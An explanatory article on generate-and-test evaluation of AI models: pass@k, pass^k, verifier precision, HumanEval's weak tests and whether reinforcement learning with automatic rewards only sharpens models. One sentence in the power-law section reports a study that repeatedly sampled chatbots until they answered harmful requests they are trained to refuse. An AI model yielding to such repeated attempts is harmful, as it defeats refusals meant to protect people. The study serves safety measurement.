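# Repeated Sampling, Verifiers and Pass@k in Claims About AI Capability

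## What generate-and-test means and why it is disputed

Generate-and-test solves a problem by producing candidate answers and keeping only those that pass a check. The method is much older than language models, but it suits them because a language model picks its words partly at random and so can give different answers each time it runs. Many headline AI results in programming and mathematics came from this method. People disagree about how much we can learn about the model from such a result.

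Suppose a model writes a correct program for a certain kind of task one time in a hundred, too rarely to be useful on its own. Now add a test that accepts every correct program and rejects every other, and let the model try again after each rejection. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one program in 100 is correct is about 63%. With 500 attempts it is above 99%, and with 1,000 the model and test together fail on roughly four tasks in 100,000. Each attempt still has a 1% chance of being correct, so the model itself has not improved.

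### The parts and the scores

The **generator** produces the candidates, and in this case it is the model writing programs. The **verifier** accepts or rejects them. Here the verifier is a test, but elsewhere it can be a proof checker, a second model or a person.

Some verifiers never accept a wrong answer. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, call these **oracle verifiers**. Their example is a proof checker, a program such as Lean that accepts a formally written proof only if every step follows from the rules. An **imperfect verifier** sometimes accepts wrong answers. Unit tests are imperfect verifiers because they run code on only a few chosen inputs and compare the outputs with the expected ones. A sorting program that crashes on an empty list will still pass if the tests don't include one, which makes it a **false positive**. Rejecting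 a right answer does less harm than accepting a wrong one, because the generator can keep trying until it produces another right answer, but further attempts do not remove false positives.

**Selection** is choosing which candidates to submit from a larger pool. For example, a contestant who has a thousand programs but may submit only ten has to select those ten. One common method is majority voting, which means submitting the most common final answer.

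Three scores are in general use, and the same set of attempts can yield very different numbers for each. Suppose that a benchmark has four problems and a model makes three attempts at each:

| Problem | Attempt 1 | Attempt 2 | Attempt 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | right | right | right |
| B | wrong | right | wrong |
| C | wrong | wrong | right |
| D | wrong | wrong | wrong |

**Pass@1** is the share of problems the model solves with one attempt at each. Five of the twelve attempts are correct, so the best estimate is 42%. **Pass@k** is the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. Here pass@3 is 75%, because the model solves every problem except D at least once. **Pass^k** is the share of problems for which all k attempts are correct. Here pass^3 is 25%, because the model solves only problem A on all three attempts.

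*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) calls pass@k "coverage". It counts a problem as solved if a later check against the answer key finds a correct answer among the attempts, even if no one could have identified that answer without the key, which the system itself may not have had.

### Finding and checking

Generate-and-test is useful only where checking an answer takes much less work than finding one. Sudoku is the usual example. A puzzle with 30 printed digits leaves 51 blank cells. These can be filled in about 4.6 × 10^48 ways, but only one satisfies every row, column and box. Someone can check a completed grid in a minute or two by going through the 27 rows, columns and boxes, without knowing how the solver found it.

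RSA, one of the most widely used encryption schemes, depends on the same gap. It is secure only as long as nobody can split a very large number into its two prime factors. In September 2026, Stephen Weis's *RSA-896* published the factors of a 270-digit challenge number, which he had found with Anthropic's model Claude. The search took ten days and the equivalent of about 30 years on a single graphics processor, according to Markus Eisele's *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (2026). Checking the result takes one multiplication and requires no trust in the person who found it. Earlier that month, an engineer had posted a factor of a slightly smaller challenge number on social media without a credible account of the method. A single division was enough to confirm it, according to Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?*

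Other tasks are about as hard to check as to do. The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, gives the example of adding two 900-digit numbers, where the natural way to check the sum is to add them again. Some tasks are harder to check than to do. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it, and a new diet can be proposed in one sentence, though it would take years to learn whether it benefits a population.

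Medical guidelines are in much the same position as Wei's diet. Doctors can test one, but only in a trial on patients, and no hospital will run trials of a thousand candidates to find the best. Business strategies are even harder to test. A firm can follow only one at a time, the market changes in the meantime, and a good result may owe more to a competitor's mistake than to the strategy. The research behind a strategy is also hard to grade as simply pass or fail. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers who test AI systems, says that the quality of market scans and acquisition due diligence depends on context, and that experts may disagree about whether research is complete.

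People can also make a task easier to check by working on it beforehand. Wei observes that anyone with the answer key can mark a competition mathematics problem, and a thorough set of test cases likewise makes a programming exercise easy to check. Most benchmarks work this way, which should make readers a little wary of them. The key exists because somebody has already solved the problem. Without it, the same problem may be nearly as hard to check as to solve, and most problems outside a test come without a key.

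### Three claims behind one score

Readers told that an AI system solved 80% of a set of problems, with many attempts at each, may conclude that the model can produce correct answers, that the system can identify them, or that people can rely on the system in practice. These claims need different evidence, and a single percentage seldom supports all three.

Pass@k is direct evidence that a model can produce a right answer, but saying that a model "can" solve a problem means little without the number of attempts. Brown and colleagues note that a model which gives every possible text some probability, however small, will solve every problem if given unlimited attempts. The number of possible answers matters as much. On a multiple-choice question with four options, a random guesser with ten tries has a 94% chance of picking the right one at least once. For this reason, *INFUSER* (2026), which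 presents a method for training models to reason, leaves pure multiple-choice tests out of its pass@k comparisons.

Questions with numerical answers can have the same defect in a less obvious form. *Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) examined a set of probability problems whose answers took only about 30 different values. Given about 8,000 attempts per problem, a model without special training on the task reached a pass@k of 100%. The paper concludes that pass@k used in this way "confounds true capability with random chance". Blind luck can't explain a working fifty-line program or a formal proof, however, because the number of possible texts is so large.

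Brown and colleagues ran the most telling experiment on whether a system can identify the right answer. They drew 10,000 answers from a small open model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to each of 128 problems from MATH, a set of mathematical word problems. Between 100 and 10,000 attempts, coverage rose from 82.9% to 98.44%, where coverage is the share of problems with at least one right answer. They then tried to pick out the right answers without the answer key, using majority voting and a reward model, which is a second model that scores answers. Over the same range, the largest gain from any of these methods was from 40.50% to 41.41%. The same experiment could therefore be reported as 98% or 41%, depending on whether the figure measures coverage or the accuracy of the selected answers. Voting fails on some problems because the model gets them right in 1% of its attempts or fewer, and an answer that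 rare never wins a vote, however many samples are drawn.

How far users can rely on a model depends on how consistently it succeeds over repeated attempts. Dragoi and colleagues imagine two models with the same pass@1 of 50%. The first has a 50% chance of solving each problem, while the second always solves the same half of the problems and never solves the rest. As the number of attempts grows, the first model's pass@k approaches 100% and its pass^k approaches zero, but the second model stays at 50% on both. A mathematician looking for a proof would want the first model, whereas an airline that has to rebook passengers would want the second and would give it only the half of the work that it can do.

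*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k, which measures success on all k attempts at a task, for customer service. The paper distinguished finding a solution, which pass@k captures, from "reliability and consistency". GPT-4o, then among the strongest models, completed about 61% of the simulated retail tasks on a single attempt but only about 25% on all eight attempts. Those scores are out of date, but at least some newer systems still show a gap between the two kinds of score. On a group of 48 tasks in *DMAIC-Bench*, a 2026 test of multi-stage analytical work, GLM-5.3-Flash scored 54% on pass@3 and 31% on pass^3.

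*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, by running each one five times on every task in two benchmarks. Models that could solve a task often failed to do so consistently. Accuracy rose considerably over the period, but reliability improved only a little. The paper argues that how much this matters depends on whether a person reviews the system's work. A system that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant to someone who checks its output, but unacceptable working on its own.

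However, a system can be reliable even if its individual attempts are not. The model in the opening case succeeds on only 1% of attempts, so its pass^k is very low. But a system that combines the model with its test and allows up to 1,000 attempts per task will solve ten such tasks in a row more than 99.9% of the time. An oracle verifier can therefore turn occasional success into dependable success, provided that the failed attempts do no harm. A coding system meets this condition if it can discard 999 bad programs, but a customer-service system does not if it has already sent a refund to the wrong person.

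### The dispute

The first argument for crediting the whole system is that the whole system performs the task. Anthropic tells engineers that evaluating an agent means evaluating the model and the software around it "working together". People are credited in the same way. A programmer who runs the tests, reads the errors and tries again gets full credit for writing the program, despite having used a compiler. In research, one success may also be enough, because the solution to an unsolved problem is valuable by itself. Wei describes AlphaEvolve, a Google system that has improved on known results in mathematics, as a clever form of guess-and-check, and remarks that for an unsolved problem it does not matter whether the method generalises to others.

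A verifier can only select a correct answer if the generator produces one, so success depends on the generator as well as the verifier. Brown and colleagues gave several small models 10,000 attempts at each of several competitive programming problems and used the same tests to check every model's programs. Gemma-2B's success rate rose from 0.02% with one attempt to 7.1% with 10,000. Every model in the Pythia family, which had been trained on less code, stayed at zero.

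Critics accept these facts but argue that the verifier is the decisive factor, and that most real-world tasks don't have one. In the opening case, the model remains wrong on 99 of every 100 attempts, and the success rate rises from 1% to 99% only because a test can distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Stroebl and colleagues list oracle verification as "not available for most domains". Their survey of 20 papers on the subject supports this. Eight used an oracle, and in all eight it was a proof checker applied to mathematics.

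In *Verifiability*, Andrej Karpathy extends the point from using models to training them. A model can practise a task if it can start afresh, make many attempts and receive an automatic score for each. Mathematics and code meet these conditions, and Karpathy expects rapid progress there, possibly past the best human experts. He sees progress lagging in creative and strategic work, and in work that draws on context and common sense, because such work mostly does not meet them. If so, a high score on a checkable task is weak evidence about an uncheckable one, and it makes sense that some AI sceptics have credited systems that include a verifier but remain sceptical.

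Much of this dispute is about which tasks a result can be cited as evidence for. When a system finds a proof of an open conjecture and Lean accepts it, it is hard to see what objection remains, because working mathematicians can use the same verifier. A score that depends on an answer key is much weaker evidence of how well a system would write a strategy memo, for which no key exists. Software falls in between, because programmers have tests but the tests are incomplete.

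Researchers can also build new verifiers. Brown and colleagues read 105 solutions in which the small Llama model had reached the right answer to a school mathematics problem. The reasoning was sound in more than 90% of them, even on problems that the model seldom got right. Majority voting does not use that reasoning, so a verifier that could check it might have found many of the right answers that voting missed.

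## How the chance of success grows with the number of attempts

The figures for the program-writing model in the opening example, 63% after 100 attempts and 99% after 500, come from one short formula. Let p be the chance that a single attempt at a problem succeeds. The chance that it fails is 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, the chance that all k of them fail is (1 − p) multiplied by itself k times, and in every other case at least one succeeds:

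pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

When the probability p that a single attempt succeeds is small, about 1/p attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success, and 3/p attempts give 95%. A model that succeeds once in a thousand tries therefore needs about 3,000 tries to reach 95%. These figures apply when every attempt starts afresh from the same prompt. A system that reads its earlier failures before trying again may do better or worse.

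*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021), which introduced OpenAI's programming model Codex, made the formula a standard tool. The paper tested Codex on HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written Python exercises with unit tests. Across three of the exercises, the chance of success on a single attempt, p, ranged from 90% for adding one to every number in a list, to 17% for summing the odd numbers in even positions, to 0.5% for decoding a text whose letters had been shuffled in groups of three. By the formula, 100 attempts make success practically certain on the first two exercises but give only a 39% chance on the third.

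### Estimating pass@k from a sample

In practice nobody knows p. Researchers make n attempts at a problem, count the c correct ones, and may be tempted to put c/n into the formula in place of p. Chen and colleagues showed that this gives a biased answer, and used another estimator instead:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The fraction is the share of possible groups of k recorded attempts that contain no correct attempt.

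Suppose a model makes ten attempts, gets two right, and we want to estimate pass@5. There are 252 ways to choose five attempts from ten, and 56 of them include neither correct one. The estimate is 1 − 56/252, or 0.78. The simple formula with p = 0.2 gives 1 − 0.8^5, or 0.67.

The simple formula comes out low on average because a few successes too few in a sample lower the result more than the same number too many raise it. Chen and colleagues proved that their estimator, averaged over all possible samples, equals 1 − (1 − p)^k exactly. A single estimate can still be far off. With one success in ten instead of two, the estimate of pass@5 would have been 0.50, and with three it would have been 0.92. With none it would have been zero, though a model with a 20% chance of success on each attempt fails all ten more than 10% of the time. This variability is why the Codex experiments used 200 attempts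 per problem to estimate pass@k for k up to 100.

Codex solved 28.8% of HumanEval with one attempt per problem and 70.2% with 100. Chen and colleagues noted that the larger figure assumes an oracle that knows the unit tests and picks the best attempt. They measured the oracle's contribution with a further-trained version of the model, which solved 37.7% of the problems with one attempt and 77.5% when the tests chose among 100. It solved 44.5% when they instead submitted the attempt to which the model had given the highest average probability.

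The score also depends on the temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's choices are. For one mid-sized Codex model, the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. A higher temperature makes each attempt a little worse but also makes the attempts more varied, which helps when k is large because only one attempt has to succeed.

### What an average hides

Models with the same pass@1 can have very different chances of success after many attempts. The table shows pass@k for three hypothetical models, all with a pass@1 of 10%.

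| Attempts per problem | Every problem has p = 10% | p is spread evenly from 0 to 20% | A tenth of problems have p = 100%, the rest 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 10 | 65% | 58% | 10% |
| 100 | over 99.99% | 95% | 10% |
| 1,000 | practically 100% | 99.5% | 10% |

Pass@1 alone is not enough to tell which column applies. For a given average p, pass@k is highest when every problem has the same p, so putting a benchmark's overall pass@1 into the simple formula gives an upper limit on pass@k. If Codex had had a 28.8% chance on every HumanEval problem, 20 attempts would have solved 99.9% of them. It left almost 30% unsolved after 100 attempts, so its chance on many problems must have been close to zero.

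Two models can therefore change places in a ranking as k grows, though this seems to matter little when k is small. Hariri, Hinczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling*, ran 20 models 80 times on each question of four olympiad-style mathematics tests. On the hardest test, the ranking by pass@2 agreed closely with the ranking by average accuracy (0.937, where 1 means the same order). The ranking differences that people argue about occur at much larger k.

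### *Large Language Monkeys*

In 2024, Brown and colleagues took repeated sampling much further than the Codex experiments had. They used five sets of problems: school math word problems, the harder MATH set, theorems to be proved in Lean, competitive programming, and SWE-bench Lite, in which a system must fix real bugs reported in open-source software. On the first four, two Llama 3 models made 10,000 independent attempts per problem. On SWE-bench Lite, the open model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct made only 250 attempts per problem, because each attempt is a whole session of reading and editing files.

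Coverage rose steadily on all five tasks. On SWE-bench Lite it went from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250, while the best single-attempt system at the time scored 43%. Many of the curves were nearly straight over several orders of magnitude when plotted against the logarithm of the number of attempts, so each tenfold increase in attempts added roughly the same number of percentage points, about 17 for SWE-bench Lite. The gains are therefore dependable but require more and more attempts. Going from 100 attempts to 1,000 takes a hundred times as many additional attempts as going from one to ten, for about the same improvement. The curves must eventually flatten because coverage cannot exceed 100%.

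Several attempts with a cheap model could solve more problems for less money than one attempt with a more expensive model. Five attempts per problem with the DeepSeek model solved 29.6% of SWE-bench Lite for $10.80 in total. One attempt per problem with GPT-4o solved 24.0% for $39, and one with Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7% for $51. These models are all long out of date, and the comparison depends on the software's tests, which have flaws, to pick out the working repair.

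Models from the same family, tested on the same problems, also had similarly shaped curves, though the better models started at higher coverage. To raise coverage from one given level to another, weaker and stronger models in a family had to multiply their attempts by about the same factor. Brown and colleagues fitted most of the curves with an equation in which the logarithm of coverage is proportional to a power of k. They called the fits less exact than the scaling laws for training, and the fit for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the Lean theorems was visibly poor.

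### Where the power laws come from

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) describe a puzzle about the fitted equation in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* If a single attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, each further attempt multiplies the chance that every attempt fails by 1 − p, so that chance should fall exponentially. But the average across the benchmark falls much more slowly, following a power law in which each tenfold increase in attempts, for example, shrinks failure by the same factor.

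Schaeffer and colleagues tested the simple formula on individual problems, using results from the Pythia models on 128 MATH problems and from repeated attempts to make chatbots answer 159 harmful requests that they are trained to refuse. The chance of failure on each problem and request fell exponentially with more attempts, as the formula predicts. The power law appears only in the average, which mixes easy problems with very hard ones.

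After k attempts, a model will usually have solved the problems whose p is well above 1/k and few of those whose p is well below it, so the share still unsolved is about the share with p below 1/k. In the middle column of the table above, where p is spread evenly up to 20%, one problem in 20 has p below 1/100, and 5% remain unsolved after 100 attempts. One in 200 has p below 1/1,000, and 0.5% remain unsolved after 1,000. More generally, if the density of problems near p = 0 is proportional to p^(b − 1), the share below 1/k is proportional to k^(−b), which is a power law with exponent b. Schaeffer and colleagues proved this and, under mild conditions, the converse, that an average following such a power law must come from a benchmark whose very hard problems are distributed in this way.

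Levi (2024), in *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws*, had reached much the same result by assuming that the chances of failure follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between zero and one. Fitted to the data of Brown and colleagues, the exponent came out at about 0.35. With that exponent, ten times as many attempts still leave about 45% of the previously unsolved problems unsolved, and halving the number takes about seven times as many attempts. (The model sets aside a share of problems that no number of attempts will solve.)

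Levi also offered a different explanation, in which attempts are correlated and each new one adds less than the last. It fitted the curves about as well as variation in difficulty did, so the shape of an average curve cannot show which explanation is right. The problem-by-problem results favour variation in difficulty, as one would expect, since the attempts in these experiments were independent by design.

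If this is right, the exponent depends on both the model and the set of problems. Removing the hardest questions from a benchmark would give the same model a steeper curve. Llama 3 8B, for example, answered every harmful request within the budget of repeated attempts, so there was no tail of very hard cases, and its failure curve fell faster than any power law.

Schaeffer and colleagues used the idea for forecasting. They estimated the distribution of p from a limited number of attempts and calculated the rest of the curve from it, instead of extending the average curve. On artificial data with a known answer, this cut the error in the exponent about tenfold. However, the forecast depends on the shape of the distribution near zero, where the attempts provide the least evidence. A model that fails 10,000 times in a row may have a p of nearly 3 in 10,000, which would make success almost certain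 within the next million attempts, or it may have no chance at all.

### The guessing objection

Guessing can raise coverage even when the answers vary far more than in the previous section's multiple-choice and probability questions. Yona, Honovich and colleagues (2025) showed this for MATH in *Keep Guessing?*, using the same 128 problems as Brown and colleagues.

Their baseline guesses the answers that occur most often in the benchmark's training set, beginning with 2, 1, 3 and 6, without using the question. A problem counts as solved if the right answer is among the first k guesses. With 1,000 guesses, 73% of the problems count as solved. Every Pythia model did worse, including the tiny Pythia-160M, whose rise from 0.27% with one attempt to 57% with 10,000 had been one of the most striking results in *Large Language Monkeys*.

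Yona and colleagues then read ten solutions in which the largest Pythia model reached the right answer, and found the reasoning wrong in nine. In one of these, about two cyclists, the model went from 10 = 4x to x = 5, which happened to be the correct number of miles. Brown and colleagues had found mostly sound solutions, but theirs came from a stronger model working on easier problems.

The objection is weaker for strong models than the paper suggests. Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 97% with 1,000 samples, while a mixture of ten samples followed by 990 guesses from the list reached 91%. Yona and colleagues concluded that models either know an answer or can do little better than informed guessing. But going from 91% to 97% removes two-thirds of the remaining failures. The paper's adjusted score, which measures how much of the gap between guessing and perfection a method closes, works out at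 about 89% for the 1,000 samples and 67% for the mixture. The comparison is also slightly unfair to the model, because its 1,000 samples contain many duplicates, while the list never repeats an answer.

On a second set of 128 factual questions about people, places and works, guessing overtook every model tested once k was large enough. The guessing baseline does not apply to programs or long proofs, so the SWE-bench Lite result still holds. On tests with short answers, though, a pass@1,000 reported without a guessing baseline is hard to interpret.

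### Does training with automatic rewards only sharpen a model?

Researchers also use pass@k as evidence in a dispute about reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In RLVR, a model makes several attempts at a problem, a verifier marks each one right or wrong, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. RLVR has greatly improved scores in mathematics and programming, but researchers disagree about whether it teaches a model anything new or only makes it produce more often what it could already produce occasionally.

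Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models with the same models after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual problems. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was ahead by about nine percentage points at 128 attempts. In one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 kept falling.

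Suppose, for example, that a base model has a 10% chance per attempt of solving each of ten problems. Training raises that chance to 50% on eight of them and lowers it to zero on the other two. Pass@1 rises from 10% to 40%, but pass@100 falls from nearly 100% to 80%. The base model has the higher pass@k from k = 16 onward.

Yue and colleagues concluded that RLVR makes models better at finding solutions already within their reach, and that the base model sets the limit. Some of the base model's correct answers could have been guesses. Answers in the AIME, one of the competitions they used, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing with 1,024 tries per problem would get about 64% of them. To check for this, they read the base model's solutions to the AIME problems it rarely got right, and found at least one sound solution for five of the six problems they could judge. The same crossover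 appeared in programming, where guessing cannot explain it.

Some of their other evidence is weaker. To show that the trained model's reasoning was already present in the base model, they measured the probability the base model assigned to the trained model's solutions. It was very high, but they tested only two problems. They also tried raising the trained model's temperature to make its output as varied as the base model's. This narrowed the gap between the models only slightly, so a loss of randomness can't fully explain it.

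Distillation, in which a model learns from solutions written by a stronger one, did raise the entire curve. This makes sense if a model needs to see a new method before it can learn it, because in RLVR, as tested, the model sees only its own attempts.

In *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, Zhou (2026) proposed a mechanism for the losses. Suppose that a model solves a problem once in 100 attempts and that training uses groups of eight attempts. About 92% of these groups will contain no success, so they provide no correct solution to reinforce. Training on easier problems changes the same network, and the model may lose the rare correct solution before training has ever rewarded it.

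Zhou tested this by training Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level problems. Pass@1 rose from 10.2% to 25.1%, while pass@256 fell from 69.1% to 68.3%, a drop about the size of the variation between training runs. On MATH500, an easier set, the trained model was still ahead at 256 attempts, by 97.2% to 96.2%. The crossover is therefore not universal, although Yue and colleagues found it consistently in their experiments.

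The loss looked far larger, at 39 points of pass@256, among problems that the base model rarely solved in a single attempt but could usually solve within 256. However, the counts behind that figure are hard to reconcile, because the paper reports an average of 654 lost problems in this group but only 201 across all groups. The mechanism is plausible, but this result is weak evidence for it.

Zhou then changed the training to hold the model close to its original behaviour on any problem the base model had failed in all eight attempts, and to train normally on the rest. Pass@1 rose to 29.0% and pass@256 to 73.0%, both above the base model. Zhou presents this as preserving what the base model could do and does not claim to have taught it new solutions. The result suggests that the narrowing comes from particular training methods and is not an inevitable effect of automatic rewards. *Curriculum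 Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) goes further and argues that training on a suitably ordered series of problems can extend a model's abilities beyond those of its base model.

Part of the disagreement is about what "already could" means. If training raises p from one in a million to one in two, the base model would almost certainly fail in 256 attempts but succeed in ten million, so whether the skill counts as new depends on how many attempts are allowed. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random text would contain the solution given an astronomical number of attempts, but answer that their base models succeeded within 128 to 1,024. That is a fair reply for the problems they tested, but it does not cover longer training or models above 32 billion parameters, the largest size they tested. They also left open whether more training could eventually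 surpass the base model.

Users who have a verifier and can easily check a thousand attempts may be better off with the base model. But if a user must act on a single answer, raising p, the chance that one attempt succeeds, from 10% to 50% helps a great deal, whatever caused the increase.

### When every attempt has to succeed

If users need every attempt to succeed, the relevant score is pass^k. For a single problem with independent attempts, it is p multiplied by itself k times:

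pass^k = p^k

A model with p = 0.9 has a pass@8 of 0.99999999 and a pass^8 of 0.43. To succeed on all eight attempts with 90% probability, it would need a p of about 0.987. The counting method used to estimate pass@k also works for pass^k. With c successes in n attempts, the estimate is C(c, k) / C(n, k). Two successes in ten attempts give a pass^2 estimate of 1/45, or about 2%, whereas squaring the observed success rate of 0.2 would give 4%.

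Variation between problems lowers pass@k but raises pass^k. Training can also move the two scores in opposite directions, so it can look harmful or helpful depending on which score is used. In the invented training example, sharpening cut pass@100 from nearly 100% to 80% but raised pass^2 from 1% to 20%.

The formula also helps in reading agent benchmark results, such as GPT-4o's scores on the retail tasks in τ-bench. The model succeeded on 61% of attempts overall and solved 25% of the tasks on all eight attempts. If its chance had been 61% on every task, it would have succeeded on all eight attempts only 2% of the time. It must therefore have failed most attempts at some tasks and succeeded on nearly all attempts at others.

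## What an unreliable verifier does to the result

A user has to act on one answer, and unless the verifier is perfect, an answer that passes may still be wrong. How often passing answers are wrong depends on both the verifier and the model that produced the candidates.

### How far to trust an accepted answer

As before, let p be the chance that a single candidate is right. Let t be the share of right candidates that the verifier accepts, and f the share of wrong candidates that it accepts. The chance that a candidate is right and passes is pt, and the chance that it is wrong and passes is (1 − p)f. Bayes' rule then gives the **precision**, which is the share of accepted candidates that are right:

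precision = pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

The model in the opening example writes a correct program once in 100 attempts. Suppose its test accepts every correct program (t = 1) but also 2% of the wrong ones (f = 0.02). Out of 10,000 programs, all 100 correct ones pass, and so do 198 of the 9,900 wrong ones. Only 100 of the 298 accepted programs are correct, so the precision is 34%, even though the test classifies 98% of all programs correctly. If the test accepts only one wrong program in 10,000 (f = 0.0001), about one wrong program passes alongside the 100 correct ones, and the precision is 99%.

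The same test can be good enough for one model and nearly useless for another. If a test accepts 2% of wrong answers (f = 0.02), its precision is 98% for a model that is right half the time, but 34% for a model that is right 1% of the time. When right answers are rare, f has to be far smaller than p, the share of answers that are right, for precision to be high. Rejecting right answers also lowers precision if f is above zero. If the test also rejected half of the second model's correct programs, its precision would fall from 34% to 20%.

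More attempts do not raise the precision on a given problem. Each attempt is a new draw with the same p, and the verifier has the same error rates every time, so the thousandth program to come up is no more likely to be right, if it passes, than the first. Extra attempts only make it more likely that something passes. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, proved that the chance of submitting a right answer equals the precision multiplied by the chance that the verifier accepts at least one candidate. For the model in the example, with f = 0.02, this gives:

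| Attempts allowed | At least one attempt is right | The submitted program is right |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% | 8.8% |
| 100 | 63% | 32% |
| 1,000 | over 99.99% | 34% |

The flaw in the test has little effect on the result when the model makes ten attempts. After a thousand attempts, the model has almost certainly written at least one correct program, but the system submits a wrong one two times out of three.

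### HumanEval and its missing tests

Measuring f requires a better check to compare against. Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023) built one for HumanEval, the Python exercises on which OpenAI tested Codex. In *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, they raised the average number of tests per exercise from 9.6 to 764 and called the result HumanEval+. They had ChatGPT write about 30 awkward inputs for each exercise, altered these automatically to make about a thousand more, and compared each program's output with that of a reference solution.

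On the new tests, GPT-4's score fell from 88.4% to 76.2%, and ChatGPT's from 73.2% to 63.4%. Two open models that had scored no higher than ChatGPT on the old tests beat it on the new ones. One ChatGPT program that passed the old tests was supposed to return the elements that two lists have in common, in sorted order. It sorted them and then converted the list to a set, which does not keep the order, but the output happened to be right on the few original inputs.

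Liu and colleagues also found defects in 18 of the 164 original reference solutions. One, a date-checking program, lacked a pair of brackets and so rejected 31 December 1999. The choice of tests mattered more than their number. About 16 tests per exercise, picked largely because they had caught other models' mistakes, lowered GPT-4's score to 78.0%, nearly as far as all 764 did.

### Weaker models and false positives

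When an exercise has both a short original set of tests and a fuller one, researchers can use the original tests as the verifier and the fuller set to check the programs that pass. Stroebl and colleagues did this for models ranging from small open ones to GPT-4o, using at least 200 programs per HumanEval exercise for most models. They repeated the experiment with 50 programs per task on MBPP, another collection of short Python tasks with an extended set of tests. They used the two results for each program to calculate the accuracy each model would approach if it had unlimited attempts to pass the original tests and stopped at the first success.

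This limit rose almost linearly with a model's accuracy on a single attempt. For many of the weaker models, it was below what GPT-4o achieved with one attempt and no verifier, so no amount of sampling will let them match GPT-4o's single-attempt result if the original tests are the only check.

Most of the effect came from exercises with poor tests. The original tests had a precision below 90% on 70 of the 150 HumanEval exercises in this part of the analysis, and the gap between weak and strong models was wider on those 70. In a sample of ten wrong programs that had passed, Stroebl and colleagues found logical errors, neglected edge cases and code too slow for large inputs. One program was meant to return the positive numbers in a list but also cut off their decimals. It passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers. A few of the errors are debatable, since the exercises do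 not always specify what should happen with, for example, an empty list.

Iyengar repeated the comparison with 17 models and found that f, the share of wrong programs that passed HumanEval's tests, rose with ability, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a weak model, to 31% for GPT-4o. Stroebl and colleagues found the opposite trend in a different quantity, the share of accepted programs that were wrong. The two findings can both hold because a strong model writes few wrong programs, though those few are presumably close to right and hard to catch. For example, a weak model that is right 10% of the time and has an f of 1.5% has a precision of 88%, while a strong model that is right 90% of the time has a precision of 97% even with an f of 31%. Either quantity may be called a "false positive rate", so readers need to know which one the writer means.

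### When to stop trying

So far a wrong answer has counted the same as no answer. In practice it can be much worse, for instance when a bug reaches customers. Let a right answer be worth 1, let a wrong one cost C, and let no answer be worth nothing. If the precision is q, accepting an answer is worth q − (1 − q)C on average. This is positive only if

q > C / (1 + C)

If an error does as much harm as a success does good, accepted answers are worth having only when precision exceeds 50%. If an error does four times as much harm, precision must exceed 80%. In general, if an error does C times as much harm as a success does good, there must be more than C right answers for every wrong one among those accepted. The model with p = 0.01 and f = 0.02 has about one right program for every two wrong ones among those accepted, so they are worth having only if an error does less than half as much harm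 as a success does good. With f = 0.0001, they are worth having even if an error does 100 times as much harm.

On a single problem this rule gives the same answer at every attempt. On a mixture of problems it does not, because failed attempts are evidence that the current problem is hard. Stroebl and colleagues modelled this with rates measured for Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval+. They called 58% of the exercises easy, with p = 0.87, and 42% hard, with p = 0.13. The verifier accepted every right program and a quarter of the wrong ones. The formulas then give the following figures for each attempt, provided that the verifier has rejected all the earlier ones:

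| Attempt | Chance that the exercise is hard | Precision if this attempt passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42% | 84% |
| 2 | 83% | 58% |
| 3 | 97% | 42% |
| 4 | 99.5% | 38% |

The number of attempts the system should make depends on how much harm an error does relative to the benefit of a success. If the harm equals the benefit, the system should give up after two attempts. If the harm is twice the benefit, it should make only one. If the harm is ten times the benefit, the required precision is 91%, and the system should not try at all. But if the harm is less than about 0.6 times the benefit, the system should never give up, because the precision on hard exercises levels off at 37%.

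The experiment itself gave similar results. Stroebl and colleagues shuffled the 200 programs for each exercise a thousand times and recorded the average reward after each number of attempts, ignoring the cost of computing. When the penalty for an error was four times the reward for a success, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models. Across the experiment, it was often below ten. In the Code Llama and Command families, though, false positives became more common only slowly with extra attempts, so the best number was much higher, especially when the penalty for errors was small. The researchers could not explain the difference. They also had no evidence on how large the penalty would be in any real deployment, so the finding that the best number is often below ten is limited to the models, tests and penalties they tried.

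### Verifiers that give a score

Many verifiers return a score instead of a verdict. A second language model might rate an answer from 0 to 10, and the user sets the minimum score for accepting it. Raising this threshold lowers both t and f. Plotting t against f for every possible threshold gives the verifier's ROC curve.

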